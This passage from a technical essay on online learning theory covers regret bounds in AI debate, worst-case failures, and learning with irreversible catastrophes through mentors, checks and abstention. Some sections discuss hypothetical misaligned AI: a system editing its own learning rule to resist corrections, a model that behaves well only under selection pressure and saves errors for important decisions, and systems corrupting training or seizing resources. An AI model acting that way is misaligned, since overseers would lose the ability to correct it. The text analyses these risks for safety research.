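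Whether the experiments refute Christiano therefore depends on the comparison class. He told Dai that he had no explicit class in mind. When he says that a model can learn to do X, he roughly means that it competes with some set of hypotheses that includes one that does X. Nobody can calculate the regret without a defined class, so his claim is more of an informed guess about training than a guarantee.

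### Why debaters should minimise regret

Debate is a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judges which model won. The hope is that people can judge arguments about questions they couldn't answer themselves.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as an online learning problem. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, answers a yes-or-no question and argues for that answer, and another, the Responder, argues against it. Both see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges, but not which arguments will convince the actual judge. The judge is reliable in the sense that a Proposer with the correct answer always has a line of argument that no Responder can defeat, and one with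 the wrong answer never does. The goal is to limit how many wrong answers the Proposer gives.

In earlier formal work, each debater tried to win. This gives the Responder no useful goal if its designers judge it by its worst case, because a Proposer who always uses an unbeatable argument for the correct answer will win all T rounds, whatever the Responder does. Every Responder strategy, including always conceding, therefore has the same worst case.

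Lechner and colleagues instead measure the Responder's regret, which is its number of losses minus the number of rounds, U, in which the Proposer's argument was unbeatable. The Proposer's regret equals its number of losses, because a Proposer who knew the judge could win every round. The Proposer's answer is correct in all U unbeatable rounds, and exactly one debater loses each round, so

wrong answers ≤ T − U = (Proposer's losses) + (Responder's losses) − U = (Proposer's regret) + (Responder's regret).

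If both debaters have low regret, the Proposer gives few wrong answers.

A Proposer whose goal is to win can win every round with the wrong answer. Suppose the same question comes up in every round and the Proposer has two possible arguments. With the sound argument, the judge always gives the correct answer. With the unsound one, the judge agrees with whatever the Responder says. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries another combination only after losing. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If the Responder concedes, the Proposer wins and never changes its answer, so it is wrong in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the Proposer therefore gives at least 250 wrong answers in expectation, even though it expects to lose at most 1.5 rounds. A Responder with zero regret disputes every answer, so the unsound argument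 always loses. The Proposer then finds the right combination after 1.5 losses on average, and gives at most 1.5 wrong answers in expectation.

### When cooperation helps

Low worst-case regret isn't always achievable, and Lechner and colleagues give an example in which opposed debaters fail for this reason. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge reveals whatever the debaters say. The other questions are ordinary, endless in number, and always have the answer no. For each ordinary question, one of the Proposer's two arguments is unbeatable, but the Proposer can't tell which. If each of T rounds brings a new ordinary question, the Proposer loses about half of them to a determined Responder, so no Proposer can guarantee a regret below T/2.

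A Proposer that guesses at random whenever the special question comes up also has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it is optimal by this measure. If the special question comes up in every round, half of the Proposer's answers are wrong. Debaters who cooperate to reduce wrong answers would remember the judge's first verdict and make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues say in their introduction that learning is impossible for opposed debaters in cases like this, but their proof supports only a weaker claim. An opposed Proposer that remembered the verdict on the special question would make at most one mistake, and its worst-case regret would still be T/2. The example shows that a foolish strategy can minimise worst-case regret, not that opposed debaters must use one.

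For cooperating debaters who don't randomise, Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension that equals the best possible mistake bound. It resembles the Littlestone dimension, except that the debaters never learn which of their past answers were wrong, so they have to track how many mistakes they would have made under each judge who is still possible.

They suggest that developers explore training with cooperating models. This is a reasonable way to learn faster, but their definition of cooperation assumes that both debaters want the correct answer. Developers who could rely on that would need debate much less.

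### A few wrong verdicts

Human judges make mistakes, and debate is very sensitive to them. Suppose the same question comes up in every round and there are 40 possible arguments. If the correct answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge, whichever debater uses it. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, so they know the answer after 20 rounds. If they alternate between yes and no until then, they make 10 mistakes, and the debate learning dimension is also 10.

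Suppose the judge wrongly says no the first 20 times it hears the convincing argument. The debaters have to try each argument 21 times before they can rule it out, and in the meantime they have little evidence about the answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that with dimension d and k wrong verdicts, any learner can be forced to make about dk mistakes in expectation over 4dk rounds. With d = 10 and k = 20, that is about 200 mistakes in 800 rounds, so wrong verdicts in at most 2.5 per cent of rounds lead to wrong answers in about 25 per cent. In ordinary online learning with a Littlestone dimension of 10 and 20 wrong labels, the corresponding bound is about 44 mistakes, if its constants are 1.

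A randomised strategy makes at most 16dk mistakes in expectation. The debaters run 4k copies of the optimal learner for a reliable judge and give the answer that most copies favour. A randomly chosen copy conducts each debate, and only that copy learns from the verdict, so at most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these have received only correct verdicts. The chosen copy is therefore both wrong and correctly trained with probability at least 1/4. A copy that has received only correct verdicts can be wrong at most d times when chosen, so this happens at most 4dk times across all copies, and the majority is wrong at most 16dk times on average.

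More debates don't always reduce the error rate. In another example, every question has the same answer, and one in four combinations of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many debates they hold. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the arguments, the chance of a correct verdict is 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then contain no information, and half of the debaters' answers are wrong. If the debaters instead saw labels, a third of them wrong, their error rate could approach one third.

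### Systems that change how they learn

A regret bound also assumes that the algorithm stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that the bound no longer holds once a system can edit its own update rule or the set of hypotheses it considers. Such a system may still process every correction but learn less and less from each one.

For example, if Hedge runs with 1,000 experts for 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.074. If the system cut its learning rate to a hundredth of that, it would still update after every round, but the regret bound would rise from 186 to about 9,300, or nearly one mistake per round. If it deleted the best expert, it would have no regret bound relative to that expert.

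Wang and colleagues suggest that a system might make such edits because corrections reduce the reward it expects. Their evidence that learners tend to develop this way is weak. In a small synthetic experiment, they compared a classifier that stopped training at a set limit with one that continued. Both were about 92 per cent accurate on ordinary test data. After the same corrective training, accuracy on held-out corrections improved by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second, with a reported uncertainty of more than 0.3 points on each figure. Neither classifier edited its own learning rule, and Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy illustration.

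Treating each self-edit as an action of a larger learner whose own rules stay fixed would not be enough to restore the guarantee, because an edit that stops the system from learning affects every later round, much as choosing the left door does in the door game. Standard regret ignores that effect, and no learner can guarantee low policy regret if such traps are possible.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it maintains the system's performance and leaves the system sufficiently able to learn from corrections. Developers could test the second condition by giving the edited system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes on related cases. They would have to run the test from outside the system so that the system could not alter it.

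## Why low regret does not bound the worst single failure

Even where a regret bound applies in full, it limits only the sum of the learner's extra losses over the whole game. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 1,858. If the largest possible loss in a round is 1, the learner can suffer about 1,858 more worst-case losses than the best expert and still be within the bound. Those losses would fall in less than 0.2 per cent of the rounds, but the bound doesn't restrict which rounds they are.

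### When the losses come

Suppose all 1,000 experts are right for 990,000 rounds, after which 999 err in every round and one stays right. Their weights are equal when the change comes, so Hedge at first follows the right expert with probability 1/1,000. At the learning rate behind the bound of 1,858, that expert needs about 930 rounds to reach half the total weight. Hedge makes about 930 mistakes in expectation, most of them in close succession. The adversary chooses when the change comes, and the regret stays well within the bound.

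The same total regret can also come from a few large losses or many small ones. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, give the example of a doctor treating patients with drugs, who cares whether a regret of 10 comes from ten severe complications or a thousand minor side effects. They also show that for any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound and still makes infinitely many mistakes.

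For some problems, low regret requires repeatedly choosing the worse option. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments with fixed but unknown success rates. If the doctor permanently stops using the treatment that seems worse, a few unlucky results may have ruled out the better one, and regret then grows in proportion to the number of patients. Dann and colleagues show that expected regret can be sublinear for every such pair of treatments only if the doctor keeps trying both forever, although the doctor can try the apparently worse one less and less often.

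Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, propose limiting each round separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the best action and the one chosen in round t must stay within a limit that shrinks with t, at best like 1/√t. Algorithms that permanently discard bad actions can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors. If the constant in their bound is 1, then with two treatments and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.16 for the thousandth patient and 0.006 for the millionth.

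This is an improvement for clinical trials, but it compares average results. If a death counts as a loss of 1, a treatment that kills one more patient in 10,000 than the alternative has an average loss only 0.0001 higher. The guarantee also assumes that each treatment's success rate stays fixed, whereas an adversary can make a treatment that has always worked fail on the next patient.

### When one loss can be very large

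If a loss can be as large as B, the designer can divide all losses by B, run Hedge, and multiply the resulting bound by B:

regret ≤ B√((T ln N)/2).

However large the maximum loss B is, the bound allows the learner to lose as much as 1,858B more than the best expert, which is equal to 1,858 worst-case losses. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a disaster has a loss of a million. The bound is then about 1.86 billion. It no longer rules out a learner that makes an ordinary mistake in every round, because that learner's total loss is only a million.

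The bound rules out a single disaster only if it is less than B, which requires T ln N to be less than 2. That holds for at most two rounds with two experts, and not even for one round with 1,000. A perfect expert helps, but the halving algorithm may still make 9 mistakes while finding it among 1,000, and each mistake may be a disaster.

A better algorithm can't solve this. Suppose someone has to cut either the red or the blue wire on a bomb, two experts disagree about which one to cut, and there is no other information. In the worst case, the chance of cutting the wrong wire is at least one half, so the expected regret from this single round is at least B/2.

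If losses have no upper limit, regret per round can approach zero while individual losses keep growing. Suppose a learner matches its benchmark except in rounds 4, 16, 64 and so on, where its extra losses are 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million rounds its regret is 1,022, or about a thousandth per round, and a single extra loss of 512 accounts for about half of it. The control theorist Dimitar Ho and three co-authors gave counterexamples of this kind in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021). They also note that a learner whose losses have a finite total always has sublinear regret.

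### Errors saved for important decisions

A learner can also make up for serious failures with successes that nobody cares about. In the Arbital essay on online guarantees, Christiano describes a predictor that does at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out, and is far better at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people.

Suppose 100,000 of a million predictions concern the trivial detail. The best human strategy gets half of them wrong, and the predictor gets them all right. Another 1,000 predictions are important, and the human strategy gets 50 of those wrong. Both are always right on everything else. The predictor can be wrong on all 1,000 important predictions and still make 49,050 fewer mistakes than the human strategy. Christiano describes the predictor as gaining a point for each trivial success and losing one for each important failure.

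He calls this very unnatural behaviour and thinks designers shouldn't have to cope with it. But in the Arbital essay on adversarial errors, he gives two reasons why errors might come at the worst time, both of which he admits are outlandish. First, developers who repeatedly keep the models that score best might end up with one that does well only because good scores ensure its survival, and its behaviour could change once that pressure ends. Second, a system might give some probability to the hypothesis that its world is a simulation about to stop. That hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the system acts on it.

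Christiano expects further feedback to correct the system eventually in both cases, but that doesn't help if the first error is irreparable.

### Two ways to repair the guarantee

One fix is to give important decisions more weight. Suppose designers count an error on an important decision as 1,000 errors. The human strategy's total loss rises to 50,000 + 50 × 1,000 = 100,000, while a predictor that gets all the important decisions wrong has a loss of 1,000,000.

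The regret bound needn't rise a thousandfold. In Hedge's proof, each round contributes a term proportional to the square of the largest loss possible in that round. If bₜ is this largest loss, the proof gives

regret ≤ √((ln N/2) × Σ bₜ²).

With 1,000 human strategies as experts, the regret bound is about 58,800. The learner's expected weighted loss is then at most 158,800, so it gets at most about 159 of the 1,000 important decisions wrong in expectation. Giving the important decisions even more weight lowers this limit towards 109, which is the human strategy's 50 errors plus 59 more for learning. The designers must be able to tell which decisions are important and know roughly how many there will be.

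Weighting therefore works well against errors saved for important decisions when there are many such decisions. If there is only one, the same formula gives a regret bound of 1.86 times its weight, which is too large to rule out getting that decision wrong.

Christiano suggests a different fix, comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself. One modification follows the predictor except on the important decisions, where it uses human judgement. This modification makes 50 mistakes in the example, so the predictor's regret relative to it is 950. A regret bound below 950 would rule out the predictor's behaviour.

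But if there are 1,000 such modifications and Hedge's bound applies to them, the predictor may have a regret of up to 1,858, so the bound still permits its behaviour. With 10,000 important decisions, the same behaviour would produce a regret of about 9,500, which the bound rules out. This repair stops trivial successes from offsetting important errors, but the bound still allows some regret, and a single important error adds only one unit. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying.

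### Low stakes and high stakes

These repairs fail when one decision matters enormously. In the essay *low stakes alignment*, Christiano therefore separates such situations from low-stakes ones, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters in low-stakes situations, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system, so retraining can correct bad behaviour before the damage becomes serious. This requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources.

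His formal definition assigns a utility to each possible output in each round. This is the utility people could expect if the system gave that output and then behaved as an aligned system, roughly one that does what they want, in all later rounds. Let ρ be the largest difference in utility between two outputs, and k the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. The low-stakes goal is to come within order ρk√T of an aligned system's total utility.

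Suppose a system makes a million decisions, with a delay of 1,000 decisions before it learns from each one, and the constant in the bound is 1. If no decision can destroy more than a billionth of the total value at stake, the shortfall is at most 0.1 per cent of that value. If one decision can destroy a thousandth of it, the bound is 1,000 times the total value, so it guarantees nothing.

This definition counts all the later consequences of a decision in the round when the system makes it. In the door game, the trap that standard regret misses now appears as a single loss of 999, so ρ is 999. But the bound for 1,000 rounds is then about 31,600, far above the learner's maximum possible loss of 999. The door game is still a high-stakes problem under this more careful definition of regret.

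Christiano thinks that when stakes are low, the main difficulty is finding a good training objective. He acknowledges that nobody can compute the utilities exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. He also warns that low-stakes situations can be dangerous, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things can get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which is a disaster by itself.

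He calls the remaining problem "handling catastrophes" and says that researchers don't yet know quite how to formulate it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why training for average performance may not solve it. Suppose an assistant suggests something disastrous once in ten million requests. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, this adds 0.0000001 to the average loss, so removing it would barely improve the average that training minimizes. But over a billion requests, it leads to about 100 disasters. Current methods estimate such risks by searching for inputs that cause a disaster, but there are far too many inputs to search thoroughly.

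### A control problem with an exact answer

Control theorists often judge a system by its peak, the furthest it strays from its target. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) calculates the lowest peak that any controller can guarantee in one simple problem and compares that peak with regret.

In this preprint from August 2026, a controller tries to keep a number x close to zero. It might be the difference between a tank's temperature and the desired temperature. In each round, x changes according to

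xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

Here uₜ is the controller's correction and wₜ is a disturbance between −1 and 1 that an adversary chooses. The number a is fixed, but the controller knows only that it lies between −Δ and Δ. If a is 5, an uncorrected deviation grows fivefold each round, and if a is −5, the deviation also changes sign each round.

A controller that knew a could cancel the first term with uₜ = −a xₜ, and x would never go beyond 1 in either direction. Ho proves that without this knowledge the lowest peak that any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ. For Δ = 5, the adversary can force a peak of 6 as follows:

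1. x starts at 0, and the adversary pushes it to 1 or −1. Because a was multiplied by zero, this reveals nothing about a. If the controller also pushes in this round, the adversary pushes in the same direction, which makes x larger still.
2. The controller chooses its next correction. The adversary then picks a = 5 or a = −5, whichever makes a x point in the same direction as the correction.
3. The adversary adds a disturbance of 1 in that direction too, and the deviation is now at least 5 + 1 = 6.

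The adversary may choose a this late because both values fit everything that has happened so far.

The best controller tracks the interval of values a could still take and acts as if a were its midpoint. With Δ = 5, the midpoint is 0 at first, so the controller makes no correction when x reaches 1. If x then jumps to 6, a must be 5, and from then on the controller keeps x within 1 of zero. If the adversary instead moves x only to 4, a must lie between 3 and 5. The controller assumes 4, which is off by at most 1, so the next deviation is at most 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. In general, a deviation of size |x| narrows a to an interval of width 2/|x|, so the adversary can't create a large deviation without revealing more about a. Ho shows that this trade-off always keeps the peak at or below 1 + Δ.

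### Low regret with an unlimited peak, and the reverse

Ho measures regret against a controller that knows *a* from the start. That controller's deviations follow from its own corrections, so this is a form of policy regret. The first comparison counts a mistake whenever the deviation exceeds 1 + ε, for some small ε. A controller that knows *a* makes none.

A modified midpoint controller makes deliberate pushes in rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with each round number the square of the last. The pushes get larger each time, without limit. Each push produces a large deviation, which reveals the value of *a* so precisely that the controller recovers almost immediately. Each push after the first adds at most three mistakes. There are only four pushes in a million rounds, and regret over T rounds grows very slowly, on the order of log log T, but the peak deviation has no upper limit.

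This score treats a deviation of 2 and a deviation of two million as the same mistake, which might explain the result, so Ho repeats the comparison with the size of the deviation as the loss. If the controller pushes in rounds whose numbers double each time, with a force proportional to the square root of the round number, its regret is of order √T and its peak is still unlimited. In a simulation of about 2.1 million rounds with Δ = 5, the regret against 80 adversaries was never more than about 50,000, or 0.024 per round. The last push was larger than 10,000, compared with the best guaranteed peak of 6.

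The midpoint controller, which has the lowest possible peak, does badly under this loss. Suppose again that Δ is 5 and the true value of a is 1. The adversary moves x to 1/6 in the first round and then does nothing. A deviation this small shows only that a is between −5 and 7, which rules out none of the values possible at the start. The midpoint remains 0, so the controller makes no correction and x stays at 1/6. A controller given the true value of a would have returned x to zero in the next round. The regret is exactly (T − 1)/(Δ + 1), or about 167,000 over a million rounds, even though the deviation never exceeds 1/6.

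The table compares the midpoint controller with the one whose pushes come in rounds that double each time.

| Measure | Midpoint controller | Controller with growing pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1 + Δ | unlimited |
| Regret in number of mistakes | bounded | order log T |
| Regret in total deviation | order T | order √T |

Someone choosing between the two controllers by total deviation would prefer the one with the unlimited peak. Ho concludes that regret can't certify safety, which is right when nothing else is known about the controller.

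### How far this generalises

Low regret does not bound the worst single loss in any problem where single losses can be large enough, because a sum can grow slowly even if it contains very large terms. The exact value of 1 + Δ is specific to this problem. Ho assumes that the controller observes x perfectly, can make corrections of any size without penalty, and starts at zero. If a could change from round to round, no controller could guarantee a finite peak when Δ is 1 or more.

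For a system described by n numbers instead of one, Ho conjectures that the lowest guaranteed peak grows like Δⁿ, up to a factor that depends on n. With Δ = 5 and n = 10, Δⁿ is about ten million. He hasn't proved this, and he says the exact value is open even for n = 2.

The controller with growing pushes is also contrived, since no engineer would build it. Under some restrictions, low regret does provide a form of safety. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) considers controllers whose correction is always a linear function of the current state. If the costs satisfy certain upper and lower bounds, regret that grows no faster than T implies the system is stable, meaning deviations die out once disturbances stop. Ho's example doesn't contradict this, because scheduled pushes aren't a linear function of the state. But deviations in a stable system can still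 peak very high before they die out.

Low regret and safety are compatible if designers require both. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies a system with random disturbances, where the controller replaces its usual correction with a safe one whenever the state comes too close to a limit. Enforcing safety this way adds regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

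*Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023) proves both kinds of guarantee for an algorithm that tries controllers from a given list. Its bound on the total deviation contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of listed controllers that fail to stabilise the system. If each such controller doubled that term, 20 of them would multiply it by about a million.

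## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

A learner that must never cause a disaster can't find out which actions are disastrous by trying them. It needs another source of information, such as a simulator, an inspector or a person it can ask.

### Searching for disasters in advance

Christiano calls one version of this problem "learning with catastrophes". His example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The learner acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the learner saw and did. An oracle, perhaps a quality inspector, can tell whether a transcript is catastrophic, even if the episode never took place. There is no time to consult the oracle during real episodes, and if even one is catastrophic, the learner has failed for good.

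The oracle allows the learner to make its mistakes in simulation. Before each real episode, the designers do the following:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, train the learner on it with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, start the real episode.

This process must end if the learner has a mistake bound. For example, suppose the learner runs the halving algorithm on 1,000 rules for choosing between two actions, and one of those rules never makes a catastrophic choice. The search then finds at most 9 catastrophic transcripts over all episodes, and none of them happens in reality.

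The search is difficult because an episode with 100 yes-or-no observations has about 10³⁰ possible sequences to try. Christiano suggests a form of adversarial training that replaces the search with a second AI system, which plays the environment and is rewarded for provoking a catastrophe. The second system gets a fixed number of attempts before each episode, and the real episode starts only if they all fail. This method prevents catastrophes only if the second system is at least as effective at provoking them as the real world is, and Christiano doesn't think it can work on its own.

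Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. This can't be true if the oracle judges only outcomes, because some environment will produce a terrible outcome whatever the learner does. His oracle therefore calls a transcript catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Judging decisions becomes harder as systems become more capable, since a harmful action may look innocent to a human. For powerful systems, he wants the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the learner.

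### Paying for safety checks

A model based on an idea from AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor replaces the exhaustive search with occasional checks. In each round, an adversary gives every action a probability of catastrophe and a reward between 0 and 1. The learner picks an action and either carries it out or checks it, for example in a simulator. A check reveals the action's reward and risk, but the learner earns nothing in that round. If the learner carries out the action, it earns the payoff without observing it.

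The payoff is the reward minus the risk divided by τ, a risk tolerance that might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. At that tolerance, an action certain to cause a catastrophe has a penalty of 10²⁰, and the usual regret bound for Exp3 grows by about the same factor. To avoid this, the learner caps the penalty at some number z and checks risky actions more often. It checks each action with probability at least the risk divided by zτ, or with probability 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. It therefore checks every action whose penalty would exceed the cap and never carries one out, so the capped payoff equals the true payoff for every action it does carry out.

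With suitable settings, both the regret and the number of checks are of order T^(5/6), regardless of τ. For a million rounds, each is about 100,000, ignoring constants and the number of actions. The cap is z = 10, so with τ = 10⁻²⁰ the learner never carries out an action with a risk above 10⁻¹⁹. Its total chance of causing a catastrophe over the million rounds is at most 10⁻¹³.

This guarantee needs an action that never carries any risk. Doing nothing is such an action for some systems, but not for a car in traffic. The learner must also have an estimate of each risk before it checks, since the estimate determines how often to check. The estimates must never be too low, and the checking rates they imply must add up to at most a constant multiple of the ideal total. This limit on the total is very strict if read literally. If the learner only ever chooses the risk-free action, the ideal rates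 are all zero, so the estimates must be exactly zero too.

### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor instead, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI system. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees what the mentor would do and does the same.

The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T rounds gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole game, even if the risks in different rounds are not independent.

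A good average payoff doesn't ensure survival. With a risk of 1 per cent per round, the average payoff is 0.99, but the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If the risk per round is 1/√T, the average risk goes to zero as T grows, and so does the chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret in terms of survival:

regret = (mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds) − (learner's chance of surviving all T rounds).

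Both chances are calculated for the same sequence of inputs. The goal is subconstant regret, meaning that the difference between them goes to zero as T grows. Risk still accumulates during any one game, but a learner set up for a longer game must add less risk in total.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it has to transfer them from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) is the chance of surviving the round after taking action y, then

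|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to put the two far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or how this measure works, but it must be able to find out how far a new case is from earlier ones.

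Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the learner would have to match the mentor in every round. The 2024 paper proves that a learner that rarely asks the mentor for help can't do this, even when the adversary is smoothed and the class has finite VC dimension.

### Why asking seldom can be fatal

Local generalization isn't enough to guarantee low regret if the mentor may follow any policy that satisfies it. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the learner's worst-case regret goes to 1, which means the learner almost certainly doesn't survive even though the mentor certainly would.

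Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and L is 1. The game lasts a million rounds, and the learner may ask 1,000 questions. The adversary can proceed as follows:

1. It divides the range of inputs into 10,000 equal sections and tosses a coin in each to decide which action is safe there.
2. It makes the other action harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk is 1 in 20,000. The average risk is 1 in 40,000, and the risk changes slowly enough to respect local generalization.
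3. Both actions are harmless at the edges, so the coin tosses can be independent. An answer in one section gives no information about any other.

The learner can find out which action is safe in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. The risks add up to about 11.25, so the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

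The proof needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask about every section. If there were as many sections as rounds, the risk in any round would be at most 1/(2T), and even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving. For g questions, the general proof uses about √(gT) sections, which grows faster than g but more slowly than T. Most sections then get no question, while the total risk grows with T. The learner fails even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance.

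### Asking when there is no precedent

The proof needs more and more independent sections as T grows. Plaut and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the adversary is smoothed. Their algorithm first replaces the class with a finite list of policies, one of which matches the mentor exactly or almost exactly, and gives each a weight of 1. In each round, it then does the following:

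1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy as Hedge does and notes the action that this policy recommends.
3. It looks for a precedent, which is a recorded case in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If the nearest precedent is close enough, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and records the answer as a new precedent.

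The weights limit how often the recommended action differs from the mentor's. The precedents limit the damage when it does, because the mentor took the same action in a similar case. By local generalization, each wrong action adds a risk of at most L times the permitted distance. The regret is therefore at most

(number of wrong actions) × L × (permitted distance).

This product bounds the sum of the added risks. It also bounds the difference in survival chances, because the products of the learner's and mentor's payoffs differ by no more than their sums do if the learner's payoff never exceeds the mentor's.

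In an example with a million rounds, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation. The algorithm asks at random in one round out of ten and accepts precedents up to 0.0001 away. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it recommends about 100 wrong actions. Each adds a risk of at most about 0.0001, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01. The algorithm asks about 100,000 questions at random and about 10,000 more because no precedent is close enough, since about 10,000 precedents spaced 0.0001 apart cover the range.

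### What the rates mean for a million rounds

If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives these values for a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Permitted distance | Regret | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
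| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72% |

The figures get worse as the number of dimensions grows because covering the space takes far more precedents. With ten dimensions, the learner asks the mentor in almost three-quarters of the rounds, and with a regret of 0.52 it could still have only a 48 per cent chance of survival when the mentor always survives. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would require a game of 10⁴² rounds, and the learner would still ask in one round out of ten.

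The constants and logarithms also matter. In one dimension, with L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, the explicit bound in the proof allows about 3,000 wrong actions instead of 100, which raises the regret bound from 0.01 to about 0.3.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that if a class is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with such risk when the learner can ask for help. This is right about what is possible in the long run, provided that local generalization holds, but it doesn't mean that the two problems are equally hard in practice. Without catastrophic risk, a learner facing a class of Littlestone dimension 1 makes at most one mistake when some expert is perfect, regardless of the number of dimensions.

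### Earning rewards in a world with traps

A learner can survive without achieving anything. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider a learner that must also earn rewards, in an environment where its actions determine which situation comes next. The environment never resets, and some situations are traps with no way back. They define regret as the difference between the expected total rewards of the mentor and the learner when both start from the same situation and play separately for T rounds. This is a form of policy regret, so it includes the losses from falling into a trap.

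In the door game, a learner that follows this approach has no precedents when it reaches the two doors, so it asks the mentor, who shows it the safe one.

The general proof applies local generalization to the distribution of the next situation, which changes by at most L times the distance when the learner copies the mentor's action from a nearby situation. The learner never sees payoffs, so its survival guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those that measure the chance of avoiding a given set of situations. The learner therefore reaches any set of situations with almost the same probability as the mentor. If R is the bound on the total added risk, the learner loses at most (T + 1)R in reward, because even a deviation in the first round forfeits no more than the reward of the whole game. Policy regret is therefore sublinear when the added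 risk is subconstant.

The 2025 version can use any ordinary online learning algorithm in place of Hedge, and it requires fewer questions. In one dimension over a million rounds, the number of questions falls from about 100,000 to 32,000, while the added risk rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The policy regret is about 32,000, or 3 per cent of the maximum reward. In ten dimensions, the policy regret is about 53 per cent of the maximum reward, and about 53 per cent of rounds involve a question.

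The learner gets close to the mentor's reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do better. Plaut and colleagues note that Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019. Her learner approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But her proof requires a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the environment, and real systems rarely meet exactly the same situation twice.

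The assumption least likely to hold in practice is that the learner measures similarity perfectly. If it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it won't ask for help, and nothing limits the risk of the action it takes. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor, because giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical. The learner already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round, it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the learner sees the result only if it follows the policy.

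Liaw and Plaut place the most familiar situation at the origin. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward there and that the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which makes the problem much easier than if an adversary chose them.

They first show that the learner has to be careful from the start. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret after that round alone. This rules out the many bandit algorithms that begin by trying every action once.

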